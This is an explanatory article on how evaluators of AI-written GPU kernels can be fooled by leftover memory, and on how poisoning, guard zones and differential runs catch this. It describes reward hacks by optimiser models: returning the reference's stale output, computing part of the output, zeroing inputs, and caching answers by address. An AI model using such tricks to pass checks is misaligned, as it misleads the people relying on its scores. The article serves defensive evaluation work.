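# Memory poisoning and GPU sanitizers as checks on AI-optimised kernels

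## How a kernel evaluator can mistake old memory for a correct answer

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit across many threads in parallel. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in modern AI systems, such as multiplying matrices and computing attention. Memory poisoning and GPU sanitizers check whether a kernel uses memory correctly. Poisoning fills memory with known values before a run, so that a kernel that relies on memory it never wrote gives a visibly wrong result. A sanitizer adds checks to a program's memory accesses and reports illegal ones as the program runs. Both techniques are older than AI-written code, but they matter more now that AI models write and tune kernels, because an automatic program usually judges the results and can accept a kernel that has computed nothing.

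Demand for new kernels is steady because engineers rewrite the same few dozen operations for each GPU generation, number format and programming language in search of speed, as Vu and Tan describe in *RACER* (2026). *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, roughly estimates that optimised kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide. AI models have quickly become good at writing kernels. In *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang, Guo and colleagues found that the best models of early 2025 matched the speed of PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, on fewer than 20% of tasks. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) that by September 2026 GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation problems from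 the same benchmark, with verified speedups on 22 of them. This report calls an AI model or agent that writes kernels to raise its score an optimiser.

### From submission to score

The evaluator is the program that runs a submitted kernel, compares its output with a reference and times it. KernelBench contains 250 tasks, each with a reference written in PyTorch that defines the right answer. The optimiser submits a replacement, called the candidate. The evaluator makes random input tensors (arrays of numbers) in the shape that the task prescribes, runs the reference on them and keeps the output. It then runs the candidate on the same inputs and compares the two outputs cell by cell. It does this five times, with new random inputs each time. It then measures speed by doing three warm-up runs and taking the mean of 100 timed runs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

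Ouyang and colleagues sum up a model's performance as the share of tasks on which its kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds some threshold. Anyone who trains a model on the task needs a number for each single kernel. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and scored each kernel by

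S = 0.3 × correct + correct × (baseline time / kernel time),

where "correct" is 1 if the kernel passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. A correct kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed earns 1.3. A kernel that passes after returning at once might be 100 times faster and earn 100.3. Honest engineering cannot compete with that, so the whole score is only as good as the comparison.

The comparison cannot demand exact equality. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, and two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. KernelBench's evaluator therefore uses PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, a function that accepts a reference value r and a candidate value c when

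|r − c| ≤ atol + rtol × |c|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, defaults to 10⁻⁸ and the relative tolerance, rtol, defaults to 10⁻⁵. KernelBench loosens both to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones.

The absolute term can let wrong answers pass when the correct ones are small. If the candidate returns zeros, the relative term vanishes, and the test passes wherever |r| is no larger than atol. Agarwal and colleagues found that a tensor of zeros passes on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems at 16-bit precision and on 2 at 32-bit. One of these problems is a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, four thousand times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. One kernel in their results scored a speedup of 283 on this problem after writing only 0.3% of its output. Its rows summed to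 0.0026 instead of 1. The rest of the buffer presumably held values at or near zero, which the evaluator accepted as correct.

More rounds of random inputs would not have caught it. Ouyang and colleagues settled on five rounds after testing 100 generated kernels on both 5 and 100 inputs. The 50 kernels that passed all 5 also passed all 100, and the 19 with wrong values failed every time. Their argument that random testing uncovers errors in computation or memory handling with high probability is too optimistic about memory handling. A kernel's result can depend on what the memory held before the launch, and varying the inputs does not deliberately vary that. Vu and Tan judged that even an idealised test, which tries every possible input value and compares outputs within a tolerance, would expose 47 of 82 real bugs in production kernel libraries.

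### Memory that nobody clears

A programmer writes a kernel as code for a single thread, and every thread runs that code on its own slice of the data. The CPU launches the threads in groups called blocks. Each thread keeps the values it is working on in registers. Threads in the same block also have a scratchpad called shared memory, which disappears when the block finishes. Global memory is the GPU's large main store and holds tensors. Every thread can read and write it, and its contents persist from one launch to the next. Threads in different blocks cannot wait for one another within an ordinary launch, so a computation that needs all of them to finish one stage before starting the next has to store its intermediate results in global memory and read them in a second launch.

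Reserving a stretch of global memory does not clear it. PyTorch's *torch.empty* returns a tensor of a given shape filled with uninitialised data, meaning whatever bits were already there. In *Difference between torch.Tensor and torch.empty?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user printed two such tensors. One contained two zeros and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the other began with 140187750138624. Programmers request uninitialised memory on purpose because clearing a buffer takes a full pass of writes, which is wasted if the kernel is about to fill every cell anyway.

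In a PyTorch program, the leftover bits are far from random because PyTorch's caching allocator keeps freed GPU memory and hands it out again. Returning the memory to the driver, the software that controls the GPU, would force the CPU to wait for the GPU. According to *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022), the allocator rounds each request up to a multiple of 512 bytes by default and picks the smallest free chunk that is big enough. It considers only chunks that belong to the same stream, a queue of GPU work that runs in order, and it keeps a separate pool for requests under 1 MB. If the chosen chunk is much too large, the allocator splits off the remainder for later use, and if nothing fits, it asks the driver for more memory. None of these steps erases the memory, so a program that frees a tensor and then requests another of the same size will very often get the same memory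 back with the old numbers still in it.

### The stale answer

Those old numbers may be the reference solution's output. METR encountered this in early 2025 while measuring how well AI agents speed up KernelBench tasks. Its researchers inspected the solutions by hand and threw out one that was "way too fast". They believed `torch.empty` had given the candidate the memory that the reference solution had just used, which still held the correct answer. *KernelBench v0.1*, a release note from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark, lists the same fault among common reward hacks, which are ways of raising a score without doing the task.

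In December 2025 KernelBench's maintainers merged a set of tests for such hacks, in pull request 82 on the project's GitHub page, together with notes headed *Evaluation*. One test submits a candidate for square matrix multiplication that allocates memory for its result and never fills it. In an evaluator without protection, the failure runs like this:

1. The evaluator runs the reference on two matrices, say of 4,096 by 4,096 32-bit numbers. The output takes up about 67 MB of global memory.
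2. The evaluator copies the output to the CPU's memory for the later comparison and frees the GPU copy. The allocator marks the memory as available, and the numbers stay where they are.
3. The candidate calls `empty_like`, which requests an uninitialised tensor of the same shape as an existing one. Inputs and output have the same shape in this task, so the request has exactly the size of the memory just freed, and the allocator hands that memory over.
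4. The candidate returns the tensor at once, without doing any arithmetic.
5. The evaluator compares the tensor with its saved copy, finds them identical, and marks the candidate correct.

Tightening the tolerance would not help, since the match is exact. Fresh random inputs do not help either, because the reference runs first in every round and leaves that round's correct answer in memory. KernelBench's test requires the evaluator to mark this candidate incorrect. The same pull request added a speed check that attaches a warning to any candidate more than 10 times faster than the reference. A kernel that does nothing should trigger it. But the warning does not change the correctness verdict, and a kernel that does part of the work can stay below the threshold.

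Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could pass the evaluator they used to train Kevin by correctly computing only part of its output. The evaluator ran the reference immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output tensor reused the reference's memory, so any cells the kernel skipped already held the right values. Skipping half the cells might make a kernel about twice as fast, and the speedup would look like good engineering.

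Their fix was to run the candidate before the reference. When the candidate runs, the evaluator has not yet computed the answer for the current inputs, so no freed memory can contain it. From the second round on, freed memory may still contain the reference's answer from the previous round, so the fix also requires answers that change with the inputs. Some tasks don't meet this condition. The mean of a softmax, for example, is the same constant for every input, so the previous round's answer is still correct. METR removed this and similar KernelBench problems.

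Running the candidate first also creates a new weakness. If both programs receive the same input tensors, the candidate can alter them before the reference reads them. Another of KernelBench's tests covers this case. The candidate overwrites all the inputs with zeros and returns a matrix of zeros, which matches the reference's output because the reference then multiplies zeros by zeros. The trick fails when the reference runs first, because it has already finished with the inputs. Running the candidate first can also make the evaluator reject a correct result, if a legitimate kernel uses an input buffer as working space and the reference then computes from the overwritten data. Cloning the inputs before either run and giving the candidate only the copy solves both problems, because the reference always works from the originals.

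Newer evaluators have more safeguards. The one in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against hardware limits, clones inputs and also shifts the tensors' memory addresses by 256 bytes before each timed run. Its designers had seen optimisers write kernels that stored an answer, keyed by a memory address, and returned it during timing.

Run order and cloning do not control what free memory contains. A buffer of leftover zeros still passes on a task whose answers are close to zero. Ruling that out requires controlling the memory's contents, which poisoning does.

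### Three faults behind one verdict

The evaluator's comparison returns only pass or fail, so it doesn't show how a kernel misused memory. Three faults are worth distinguishing because a check that exposes one can miss another.

A kernel may leave part of its output unwritten, as in the stale-answer case, without making any faulty memory access. The evaluator reads the unwritten cells after the kernel has finished.

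A kernel may instead write every output cell but compute the values from old data, because it reads scratch memory (space for intermediate results) before writing to it. Large matrix multiplications often run as two launches. In the first, each thread block stores a partial product in global memory, and in the second, threads add up the partial products. If a thread block fails to store its part, the sum includes whatever was there before. Vu and Tan found a similar bug in the library Triton-distributed, where the output cell itself holds the running total. Each thread block adds its share of a sum s to a cell allocated with `torch.empty`, and no code sets the cell to zero first. The result is s + c, where c is the leftover value. In testing, such memory often contains zeros, in which case the kernel passes.

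Accesses outside the buffer are a separate problem, because the output can be correct in every cell while the kernel damages other data. Vu and Tan describe a kernel in flash-linear-attention, a library for a family of attention methods, that processes 4,096 elements per thread block and writes all 4,096 results even when the output has room for only 64. Those 64 match the reference, but the other 4,032 overwrite memory past the end of the output, possibly another tensor's data, and the evaluator doesn't check that memory. Seven of the 82 bugs were reads outside an allocated buffer, including one in a kernel from the library FlagGems that fetches elements past the end of its input. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026), which presents a test suite for memory-error detectors, likewise treats out-of-bounds accesses and uninitialised reads as separate types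 of violation. Out-of-bounds accesses are hard to notice in PyTorch because its caching allocator places many tensors in one large piece of memory. An access outside one tensor often lands in another tensor belonging to the same program, so the GPU raises no error.

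## Filling buffers with known values before a run

Poisoning overwrites whatever is left in memory with known values, called sentinels. A sentinel that survives, changes or spreads when it should not reveals an error. An evaluator can put sentinels in an output buffer it passes to the kernel, in the free memory from which the kernel will allocate its own buffers, or in guard zones. Guard zones are strips of memory beside a buffer, and a correct kernel never touches them.

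### An output buffer that the evaluator owns

Some evaluators allocate the output themselves and pass it to the kernel together with the inputs. GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench*, a benchmarking library from a community that runs kernel-writing contests, works this way. Poisoning is simple in such an evaluator:

1. The evaluator runs the reference and stores the answer in separate memory.
2. It fills the output buffer with a sentinel value, say −1,000.
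3. It launches the candidate and waits for the GPU to finish.
4. It compares the buffer with the stored answer. Any cell that the kernel skipped still holds −1,000 and fails, unless the right answer happens to be close to −1,000.

The second step overwrites any stale answer. The fill also catches a kernel that adds to the output buffer without clearing it first. In the Triton-distributed bug, the result would be the correct sum minus 1,000. The fill does not reach scratch memory that the kernel allocates itself, and it does not detect accesses outside the buffer.

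Filling the buffer once at the start is not enough, because an earlier run of the same kernel can leave the right answer in it. *SOL-ExecBench* reports such a case in a kernel written in CuTe DSL, a language for NVIDIA GPUs. The evaluator recorded the kernel's work as a graph, a fixed sequence of GPU operations that it could replay for timing. The kernel's code did not pass on the stream, so the arithmetic ran during recording and filled the output correctly, but the recorded graph was empty. The output passed the comparison, and the timed replays finished in almost no time. Refilling the buffer, replaying the graph once and comparing again would expose this kernel.

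The task description has to state that the output buffer arrives uninitialised. Otherwise, a kernel that adds to the buffer, on the reasonable assumption that it starts zeroed, will fail.

### Free memory, when the kernel allocates its own output

A KernelBench candidate creates and returns its own output tensor, so the evaluator has no buffer to fill in advance. It has to fill whatever memory the caching allocator might hand out:

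1. The evaluator runs the reference, copies the output to the CPU's memory and frees the GPU copy.
2. It requests tensors until they cover the free memory that the allocator holds, fills each one with the sentinel value, and frees them all.
3. It runs the candidate. The candidate's requests for uninitialised memory now return blocks full of sentinel values.
4. It compares the candidate's output with the stored answer.

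Filling free memory with a sentinel value before a run exposes output cells that the kernel never wrote and reads of scratch memory that it never initialised, because output and scratch buffers are both allocated from that memory. For example, if a thread block in a two-launch matrix multiplication fails to store its partial product, the second launch adds the sentinel value to the sum. The method does not detect out-of-bounds writes.

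Filling and freeing a single tensor of the output's size does not guarantee that the candidate will get the same block. *Peak-Memory Schedules You Can Trust* (2026), a study of how the order of operations affects memory use, reports that the allocator does not split remainders below 1 MiB off large blocks, so the block a tensor receives depends on earlier allocations. A block-level prediction of memory use was exact in only 17 of 49 GPU configurations. The fill therefore has to cover every free block, including those in the separate pool for small requests and those belonging to any other stream the kernel uses. PyTorch can also produce a snapshot of the allocator's blocks with their addresses and sizes, which an evaluator can use to write to each free block directly.

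Some memory goes unfilled either way. If the allocator gets new memory from the driver during the run, the evaluator will not have filled it. A candidate can also bypass the allocator by calling *cudaMalloc*, CUDA's basic function for reserving GPU memory.

### PyTorch's built-in fill

PyTorch can fill each tensor on allocation, so the evaluator need not guess which block of memory the candidate will receive. The setting, `torch.utils.deterministic.fill_uninitialized_memory`, is True by default, but it has no effect until the program calls `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch then fills floating-point and complex tensors with NaN ("not a number", a special value for an undefined result) and integer tensors with the largest value their type can hold.

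PyTorch's *torch.utils.deterministic*, the documentation page for the setting, lists five operations that perform the fill:

- `torch.empty`
- `torch.empty_like`, which copies the shape of an existing tensor
- `torch.empty_strided`, which also takes a memory layout
- `torch.empty_permuted`, which takes an order of dimensions
- `torch.Tensor.resize_`, unless the tensor is quantized, meaning that it stores numbers in a compressed integer form

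It is unclear from the list whether the fill also happens in C++ extensions, compiled code that a Python program loads. CUDA kernels for KernelBench usually come in this form. In PyTorch's *TensorFactories.h*, the fill is a separate function called by the `empty` family, not by the allocator. An extension that creates its tensors with `torch::empty`, the C++ counterpart of `torch.empty`, should therefore get the fill. An extension that calls *cudaMalloc* or gets raw bytes from the caching allocator does not. Whether the setting protects an evaluator depends on how the optimiser's code allocates memory, which the evaluator would have to check separately.

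The code in the same file has two limits on data types. The integer branch also handles booleans and sets them to true. The floating-point branch handles 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers but not the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that newer kernels use, so requesting a tensor in one of those formats would probably cause an error.

Besides filling memory, deterministic mode makes PyTorch pick deterministic versions of its operations and raise an error where none exists, which can change or stop the reference. An evaluator would sensibly use the mode for a correctness run and switch it off for timing, since the fills take time.

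### Guard zones beside a buffer

To catch out-of-bounds writes, the evaluator has to look at the memory next to the buffer:

1. The evaluator reserves one block that is large enough for a guard zone, the buffer and another guard zone.
2. It writes a known pattern to both guard zones and a separate fill to the buffer.
3. It gives the candidate a tensor that covers only the middle part.
4. After the GPU has finished, it compares the guard zones with the pattern, byte by byte. Any change means that the kernel wrote out of bounds.

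Vu and Tan found six bugs of this type in five libraries. In the flash-linear-attention kernel, the stray writes begin right after the valid elements, so even a short guard zone would catch them. Guard zones can also go inside a buffer that has padding between its rows. Another of the 82 bugs changed such padding without affecting the operation's result.

The guard zone has to start right after the last element. The allocator rounds sizes up to a multiple of 512 bytes, so an output of 64 32-bit numbers (256 bytes) has 256 unused bytes behind it. If the guard zone starts after those unused bytes, a short overrun lands in the gap and the evaluator doesn't detect it. The guard zone in front of the buffer should be a multiple of 512 bytes long to keep the buffer's start address aligned, because fast kernels often load several numbers at once and need that alignment.

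Zeros are a poor fill pattern because an overrun may write only zeros, which would leave the filled memory unchanged. Kernels often load zeros in place of out-of-range inputs, and many operations turn zeros into zeros. Random bytes avoid this problem, since a stray 32-bit write matches a random pattern only about one time in four billion.

Out-of-bounds reads leave the guard zones unchanged. Putting NaN in the guard zones around an input can expose such reads, but only if the value read affects the output. Writes that land beyond the guard zone also go undetected, such as a write 1 MB past the end of a buffer with a 4 KB guard zone. The method covers only buffers that the evaluator allocates, although PyTorch lets the evaluator replace its allocator with one that puts guard zones around every block.

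*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), a system that combines testing with formal proof, computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all memory after each test run. It compares hashes between runs of the same kernel, and between the kernel and a simplified version that an AI agent writes. Because the hash covers all memory, a stray write cannot land outside the checked region. However, a kernel that makes the same stray write every time produces the same hash every time, so only the comparison with the simplified version could reveal it. A guard zone needs just one run, because the evaluator knows in advance what it should contain.

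### Choosing the fill value

No single fill value exposes every misuse of old memory. The table compares four fills in a floating-point buffer. The last two columns cover a kernel that combines its data with a cell's existing contents without first setting the cell to a starting value. CUDA's *fmaxf* function returns the larger of two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

| Fill | Output cell never written | Cell used in a sum | Cell used in a maximum with *fmaxf* |
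|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Hides the fault if the answer is near zero | Hides the fault | Hides the fault unless the true maximum is negative |
| NaN | Exposes it, unless the expected value is NaN | Exposes it | Hides it |
| Large positive number | Exposes it, unless the answer is close to the fill | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Large negative number | Exposes it, unless the answer is close to the fill | Exposes it | Hides it |

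Zero is the worst fill value for testing sums because it supplies the initialisation that the kernel omitted. Vu and Tan's tool reported a read of uninitialised memory in the Triton-distributed kernel, and the report disappeared once the cell started at zero. An evaluator that fills memory with zeros hides this bug on every run, so the kernel fails only in production.

NaN is the natural choice for floating-point buffers because any sum or product that involves NaN is NaN, and comparing NaN with an ordinary number fails at any tolerance. Filling with NaN also exposes a bug that finite values miss. Matrix multiplication routines commonly compute αAB + βC, where C is the old content of the output buffer. When β is 0, the old content should not affect the result, and BLAS, the standard interface for such routines, lets the caller leave C unset. A kernel that multiplies C by zero anyway gives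 the right answer when C is finite, but produces NaN when C contains NaN or infinity.

But a NaN can disappear before it reaches the output. The function *fmaxf* returns the number when given a NaN and a number. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a kernel that computes it as *fmaxf(x, 0)* also replaces NaNs with zero. Generated kernels often lose NaNs. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, took 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted and fed them inputs with NaNs and infinities at known positions. In 868 of them, the non-finite values in the output did not match the reference's, most often because the kernel had replaced them with ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some of these kernels may never have been meant to support such inputs. They also planted the values in inputs, not in scratch memory, so their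 result does not measure how often NaN poisoning fails, but it does suggest that an evaluator should not rely on NaN alone.

Some formats have no NaN. In the common 4-bit floating-point format, E2M1, all 16 bit patterns stand for numbers from −6 to 6. Integers have no NaN either, so PyTorch fills integer tensors with the largest value of the type. This works well for 64-bit indices, which will never legitimately be 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. It works less well for 8-bit integers, whose maximum is 127, because kernels that compress numbers to 8 bits clamp everything too large to 127, so it is often a correct output.

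A finite fill value passes the check if it falls within the tolerance of the right answer. Tightening the tolerance makes such accidental matches less likely, but it can also fail correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment by Sarkar that set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 faulty cases, while false alarms rose from none to 20 among 1,882 correct controls. Using a second, different fill value removes the accidental matches without changing the tolerance.

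### Why two fills expose an unwritten cell

Suppose a kernel never writes a certain output cell. Let e be the expected value of the cell and t the tolerance. The evaluator runs the kernel twice on the same inputs, with the output filled with a the first time and b the second time. After the first run the cell still holds a, so it passes only if |a − e| ≤ t. After the second it holds b and passes only if |b − e| ≤ t. If both pass, then

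|a − b| ≤ |a − e| + |e − b| ≤ 2t.

So if the two fills are more than 2t apart, at least one run must fail, whatever the expected value is.

The tolerance in *torch.allclose* grows with the candidate's value, which in an unwritten cell is the fill itself. The two runs then have different tolerances, atol + rtol × |a| and atol + rtol × |b|, and the condition becomes

|a − b| > 2 × atol + rtol × (|a| + |b|).

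With KernelBench's 16-bit tolerances of 10⁻², fills of 0 and 1 are far enough apart that an unwritten cell cannot pass with both. They differ by 1, and their combined tolerance is only 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. In the softmax task, an unwritten cell passes with a fill of 0 because the correct entries are close to zero. It fails with a fill of 1 because the error is almost 1 and the tolerance is 0.02.

For a boolean output the comparison is exact, so t is 0 and any two different fills satisfy the rule. The only possible fills are 0 and 1, and an unwritten cell cannot match the right answer with both. Take a kernel that marks which of four numbers are positive, where the right answer is 1, 0, 1, 1, and suppose that it writes only the first two cells. If the evaluator fills the buffer with 1, as PyTorch's setting does, the result is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the kernel passes by luck. With a fill of 0, the result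 is 1, 0, 0, 0 and it fails. If the right answer had been 1, 0, 0, 0, the kernel would have passed with a fill of 0 and failed with a fill of 1.

Both runs need the same inputs. If the evaluator draws new inputs for the second run, an unwritten cell's expected value may change from 1 to 0 along with the fill, and the cell then passes both times.

The rule also covers a kernel that adds its result to an uncleared cell. The two runs then give s + a and s + b, where s is the right answer, and these cannot both be within t of s if the fills a and b are more than 2t apart. The rule doesn't cover every use of stale scratch memory. For example, a kernel might multiply the leftover value by 0.001 before adding it. Fills of 0 and 1 then change the output by only 0.001, and both runs can pass. Larger fills help, and so does comparing the two runs' outputs with each other.

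### When the expected output contains NaN

When buffers are poisoned with NaN, the code that compares the outputs must handle NaN correctly. In March 2026, PyGPUBench's checker skipped the comparison for any cell whose expected value was NaN, so any value from the kernel passed. Submissions had no practical way to exploit this at the time, because the library keeps the expected outputs at memory addresses that the kernel does not know. The fix is to count a NaN in the expected output as an error, because the test itself must be faulty.

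A fill can produce such a NaN without any cheating. In GPU MODE's usage example for the library, the test creates the expected-output buffer with `torch.empty_like` and lets the reference write into it. If PyTorch's built-in fill is on, any cell that a buggy reference skips stays NaN, and a checker with the wildcard would accept any candidate value there.

Counting every NaN as an error is too strict for operations that legitimately produce one, such as the softmax of a row whose entries are all minus infinity. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) reports that a strict check failed correct kernels when NaNs in the input carried through to the output, the opposite of PyGPUBench's fault. The paper proposes accepting a NaN from the candidate wherever the reference produces the same NaN on the same input. Shah and Shrestha similarly require the positions of NaNs and the signs of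 infinities to match exactly.

With a NaN fill, even exact matching can miss an unwritten cell. If the correct value in a cell is NaN and the candidate kernel never writes to it, the leftover fill matches the reference. A second run with a finite fill catches the error, because the cell then holds a finite number where the reference has NaN.

### What evaluators fill in 2026

Evaluators in use in 2026 guard against stale answers mostly by means other than filling the output buffer. PyGPUBench puts sentinel values in the inputs. It overwrites a random selection of input cells, less than 1% of the data, with wrong values and corrects them just before the kernel starts, so a kernel that begins reading early gets wrong numbers. The library's description doesn't mention filling the output buffer, although the evaluator owns that buffer and could easily fill it. *SOL-ExecBench* clears a 256 MB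 buffer before each timed run, but only to push old data out of the GPU's L2 cache, a small fast memory between the processors and global memory. This leaves the output buffer's contents unchanged.

Other systems check the kernel's behaviour. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator built for reinforcement learning that compares outputs on random inputs and rejects a candidate if none of its kernels written in Triton, a Python-based GPU language, runs. A kernel that runs but writes only half its output passes that second check. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes five stages of correctness testing, from a small trial run to awkward tensor sizes. One stage runs the kernel three times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs, but a kernel that reads stale memory passes if that memory holds the same values each time. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's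 AI processors, accepts a result only if the output tensors have the expected structure, and makes refreshing inputs and varying memory addresses optional.

Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 50 KernelBench problems in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* and protected specifically against the reuse of reference outputs. An evaluator can do this without a fill by keeping the reference's output allocated until the comparison ends, so that the allocator cannot give that memory to the candidate. This prevents the candidate from reusing the reference's answer for the current inputs, but the rest of free memory may still hold zeros, results from an earlier round, or the candidate's own output from a previous run.

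## Running the same kernel twice over different leftover memory

A correct kernel's output depends only on its inputs. Write f(x, m) for the output that a kernel produces from inputs x when the GPU's memory holds leftover contents m. For all inputs x and all leftover contents m and m′, a correct kernel satisfies

f(x, m) = f(x, m′).

Here x is everything the caller passes on purpose: the input tensors, settings such as a random seed, and any buffer whose old contents the operation is meant to use. The rest is m, which includes free global memory, an uninitialised output buffer and whatever earlier work left in shared memory and registers. The kernel that returns a stale answer breaks the rule because its output is part of m. The Triton-distributed reduction breaks it because its output is s + c, and c comes from m. Vu and Tan call this kind of dependence an implicit input and put 11 of their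 82 bugs in that category, which also includes tensor layouts and settings that tests never vary.

A differential run directly tests whether a kernel's output depends on leftover memory. The evaluator runs the kernel twice on the same inputs, over different leftover memory, and compares the outputs. The idea comes from ordinary CPU programs. In 2006, Berger and Zorn's *DieHard* ran several copies of a C or C++ program side by side, filled each copy's memory with different random values, and compared what the copies printed. This exposed reads of uninitialised memory in several of their benchmark programs, typically within seconds. Valgrind, a standard memory checker, confirmed the errors but ran about a hundred times slower.

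### The procedure

1. The evaluator fixes the inputs and all random seeds, and keeps a clean copy of the inputs.
2. It fills free memory, and the output buffer if it owns one, with a first pattern.
3. It runs the candidate and waits for the GPU to finish.
4. It copies the output to the CPU's memory and frees the GPU copy.
5. It fills the same memory with a second pattern.
6. It restores the inputs, resets the seeds and runs the candidate again.
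7. It compares the two outputs bit by bit.

The second fill has to come after the evaluator frees the first output. Otherwise the candidate could receive that memory again and return its own earlier answer.

Seeds matter because many tasks use random numbers. Some KernelBench problems contain layers with random weights, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they had to reset the seed immediately before building each model. When they forgot, the candidate got different weights from the reference, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. Berger and Zorn had a similar problem with the system clock, so they gave every copy of a program the same time.

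The two fill patterns need to differ in the bits that affect the output. If the output reflects B leftover bits and both fills are random, the chance that the fills agree on all of them is 2⁻ᴮ, which is negligible for a 32-bit number but one in two for a single bit. An evaluator can do better for single bits by using a random pattern and then its complement, in which every bit is flipped. Random patterns are also better than constant ones when a kernel subtracts one stale cell from another, because any constant fill cancels out.

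PyTorch's *torch.equal* compares the outputs by value instead of bit by bit. It never treats two tensors that contain NaN as equal, so a correct kernel with a legitimate NaN in its output would fail the check. It also treats 0 and −0 as equal, although their bits differ. Reinterpreting both outputs as integers before comparing them avoids both problems.

### What a second run adds to a fill

Filling free memory reaches the scratch buffers that an output fill misses, but after a single run the evaluator still has to compare the result with a reference, within a tolerance. Two runs of the same kernel can be compared exactly, because the same instructions on the same numbers in the same order give the same bits. Even a tiny difference between the runs is therefore evidence of a fault.

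The kernel that adds a thousandth of a leftover value to the right answer passes both comparisons with the reference when the fills are 0 and 1. If the right answer is around 1, the two outputs still differ in their last bits, even at 16-bit precision, so the kernel fails the bitwise comparison.

Comparing two runs of the same kernel also avoids errors in a reference implementation, because the test doesn't use one. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) describes a bug report about FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, whose gradients disagreed with a 16-bit reference. The gradients matched the same calculation at 32-bit precision, so the rounding error was in the reference.

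But two matching outputs can both be wrong. Vu and Tan found an error of this kind in a FlagGems normalisation kernel. The kernel stores 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant, and later recovers the variance from it, but it adds ε where it should subtract it, so the variance comes out too high by 2ε. The error can be smaller than the tolerance, and it is the same in every run. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found two AI-written kernels that contained no computation and still passed KernelBench's tests. The tasks were ELU and hardtanh, which both leave any number between 0 and 1 unchanged. The test inputs may have been in that range and the program may have returned its input, in which case a differential run would have passed it too. The evaluator therefore still needs to compare the output with the reference.

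A differential test also has to limit the bitwise comparison to the kernel's outputs, because any memory the kernel doesn't touch differs between runs by design. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues can compare all of memory because they don't deliberately change the leftover memory between runs.

### Dependence that two runs miss

Running a kernel twice over different leftover memory detects a stale read only if the leftover values change the output. For example, a kernel that takes a maximum gives the same output for any fill below the true result, so at least one of the two fills should be large and positive.

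Rounding can also hide the stale value. At 16-bit precision the next number above 8 is about 8.008, so adding 0.001 to 8 gives 8. The kernel that leaks a thousandth of a leftover value would pass with fills of 0 and 1 wherever the right answer is 8, but a fill of 10,000 would change the result by 10. Berger and Zorn call the general problem narrowing, where a program reduces a large region of data to very little output. Kernels that return the position of the largest entry do this, and so do kernels that compress their results to 4 bits.

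Changing the leftover memory can't expose a bug in a branch that the kernel never takes. A kernel might use an uninitialised cell only when two entries tie or when a mask hides a whole row, so the evaluator should repeat the pair of runs on several kinds of input. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues draw their inputs from ten families of distributions, which include sparse tensors as well as ties, masks and lengths chosen to steer the kernel into different branches.

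Shared memory and registers are harder to control, because PyTorch has no way to fill them. An evaluator could launch a kernel that writes a pattern to shared memory just before the candidate starts, but the pattern may be gone by the time the candidate's blocks begin. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* reports that the benchmark's designers could not establish a reliable ground truth for uninitialised reads of shared memory.

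A kernel may also read a value it shouldn't and then discard it. *LARK* (2026), a system that verifies AI-written kernels with the proof language Lean, rejected a softmax kernel adapted from the library llm.c because each thread reads a neighbouring output cell while another thread may be writing to it. The kernel never uses the value, so it is independent of m by the definition above, and a differential run is right to pass it. But a later edit that used the value would turn the faulty read into a real bug.

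Vu and Tan's tool checks whether a kernel's output depends on leftover memory, for all possible leftover values at once. It runs the kernel on algebraic symbols instead of numbers and gives each uninitialised cell its own symbol. If any of these symbols remains in the final expression for an output after cancellation, the kernel depends on leftover memory. The arithmetic is exact, so rounding cannot hide even a small effect. However, the tool rejected 499 of 2,408 production kernels, some because their control flow depended on the data, whereas a differential run works on any kernel that launches.

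### Wafer's 104× kernel

Wafer, a startup whose AI agent writes GPU kernels, described one of its own failures in *Case Study* (January 2026). The agent was working on a KernelBench task that applies a linear layer, then dropout (which randomly zeroes some values during training), then a softmax. It combined all three in one kernel for AMD's MI300X GPU. The evaluator accepted the kernel and reported a speedup of 104.89.

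The kernel requested more shared memory than the GPU has. Each thread block handled one row of 16,384 numbers, which took up 65,536 bytes at 4 bytes each, exactly the hardware limit. The agent had also declared two arrays of 32 numbers for finding the row's maximum and sum, which brought the total to 65,792 bytes, 256 over the limit. Version 6 of ROCm, AMD's software for running GPU programs, did not report an error. According to Wafer, the kernel launched, used uninitialised memory for the two small arrays, and produced garbage in 0.020 ms.

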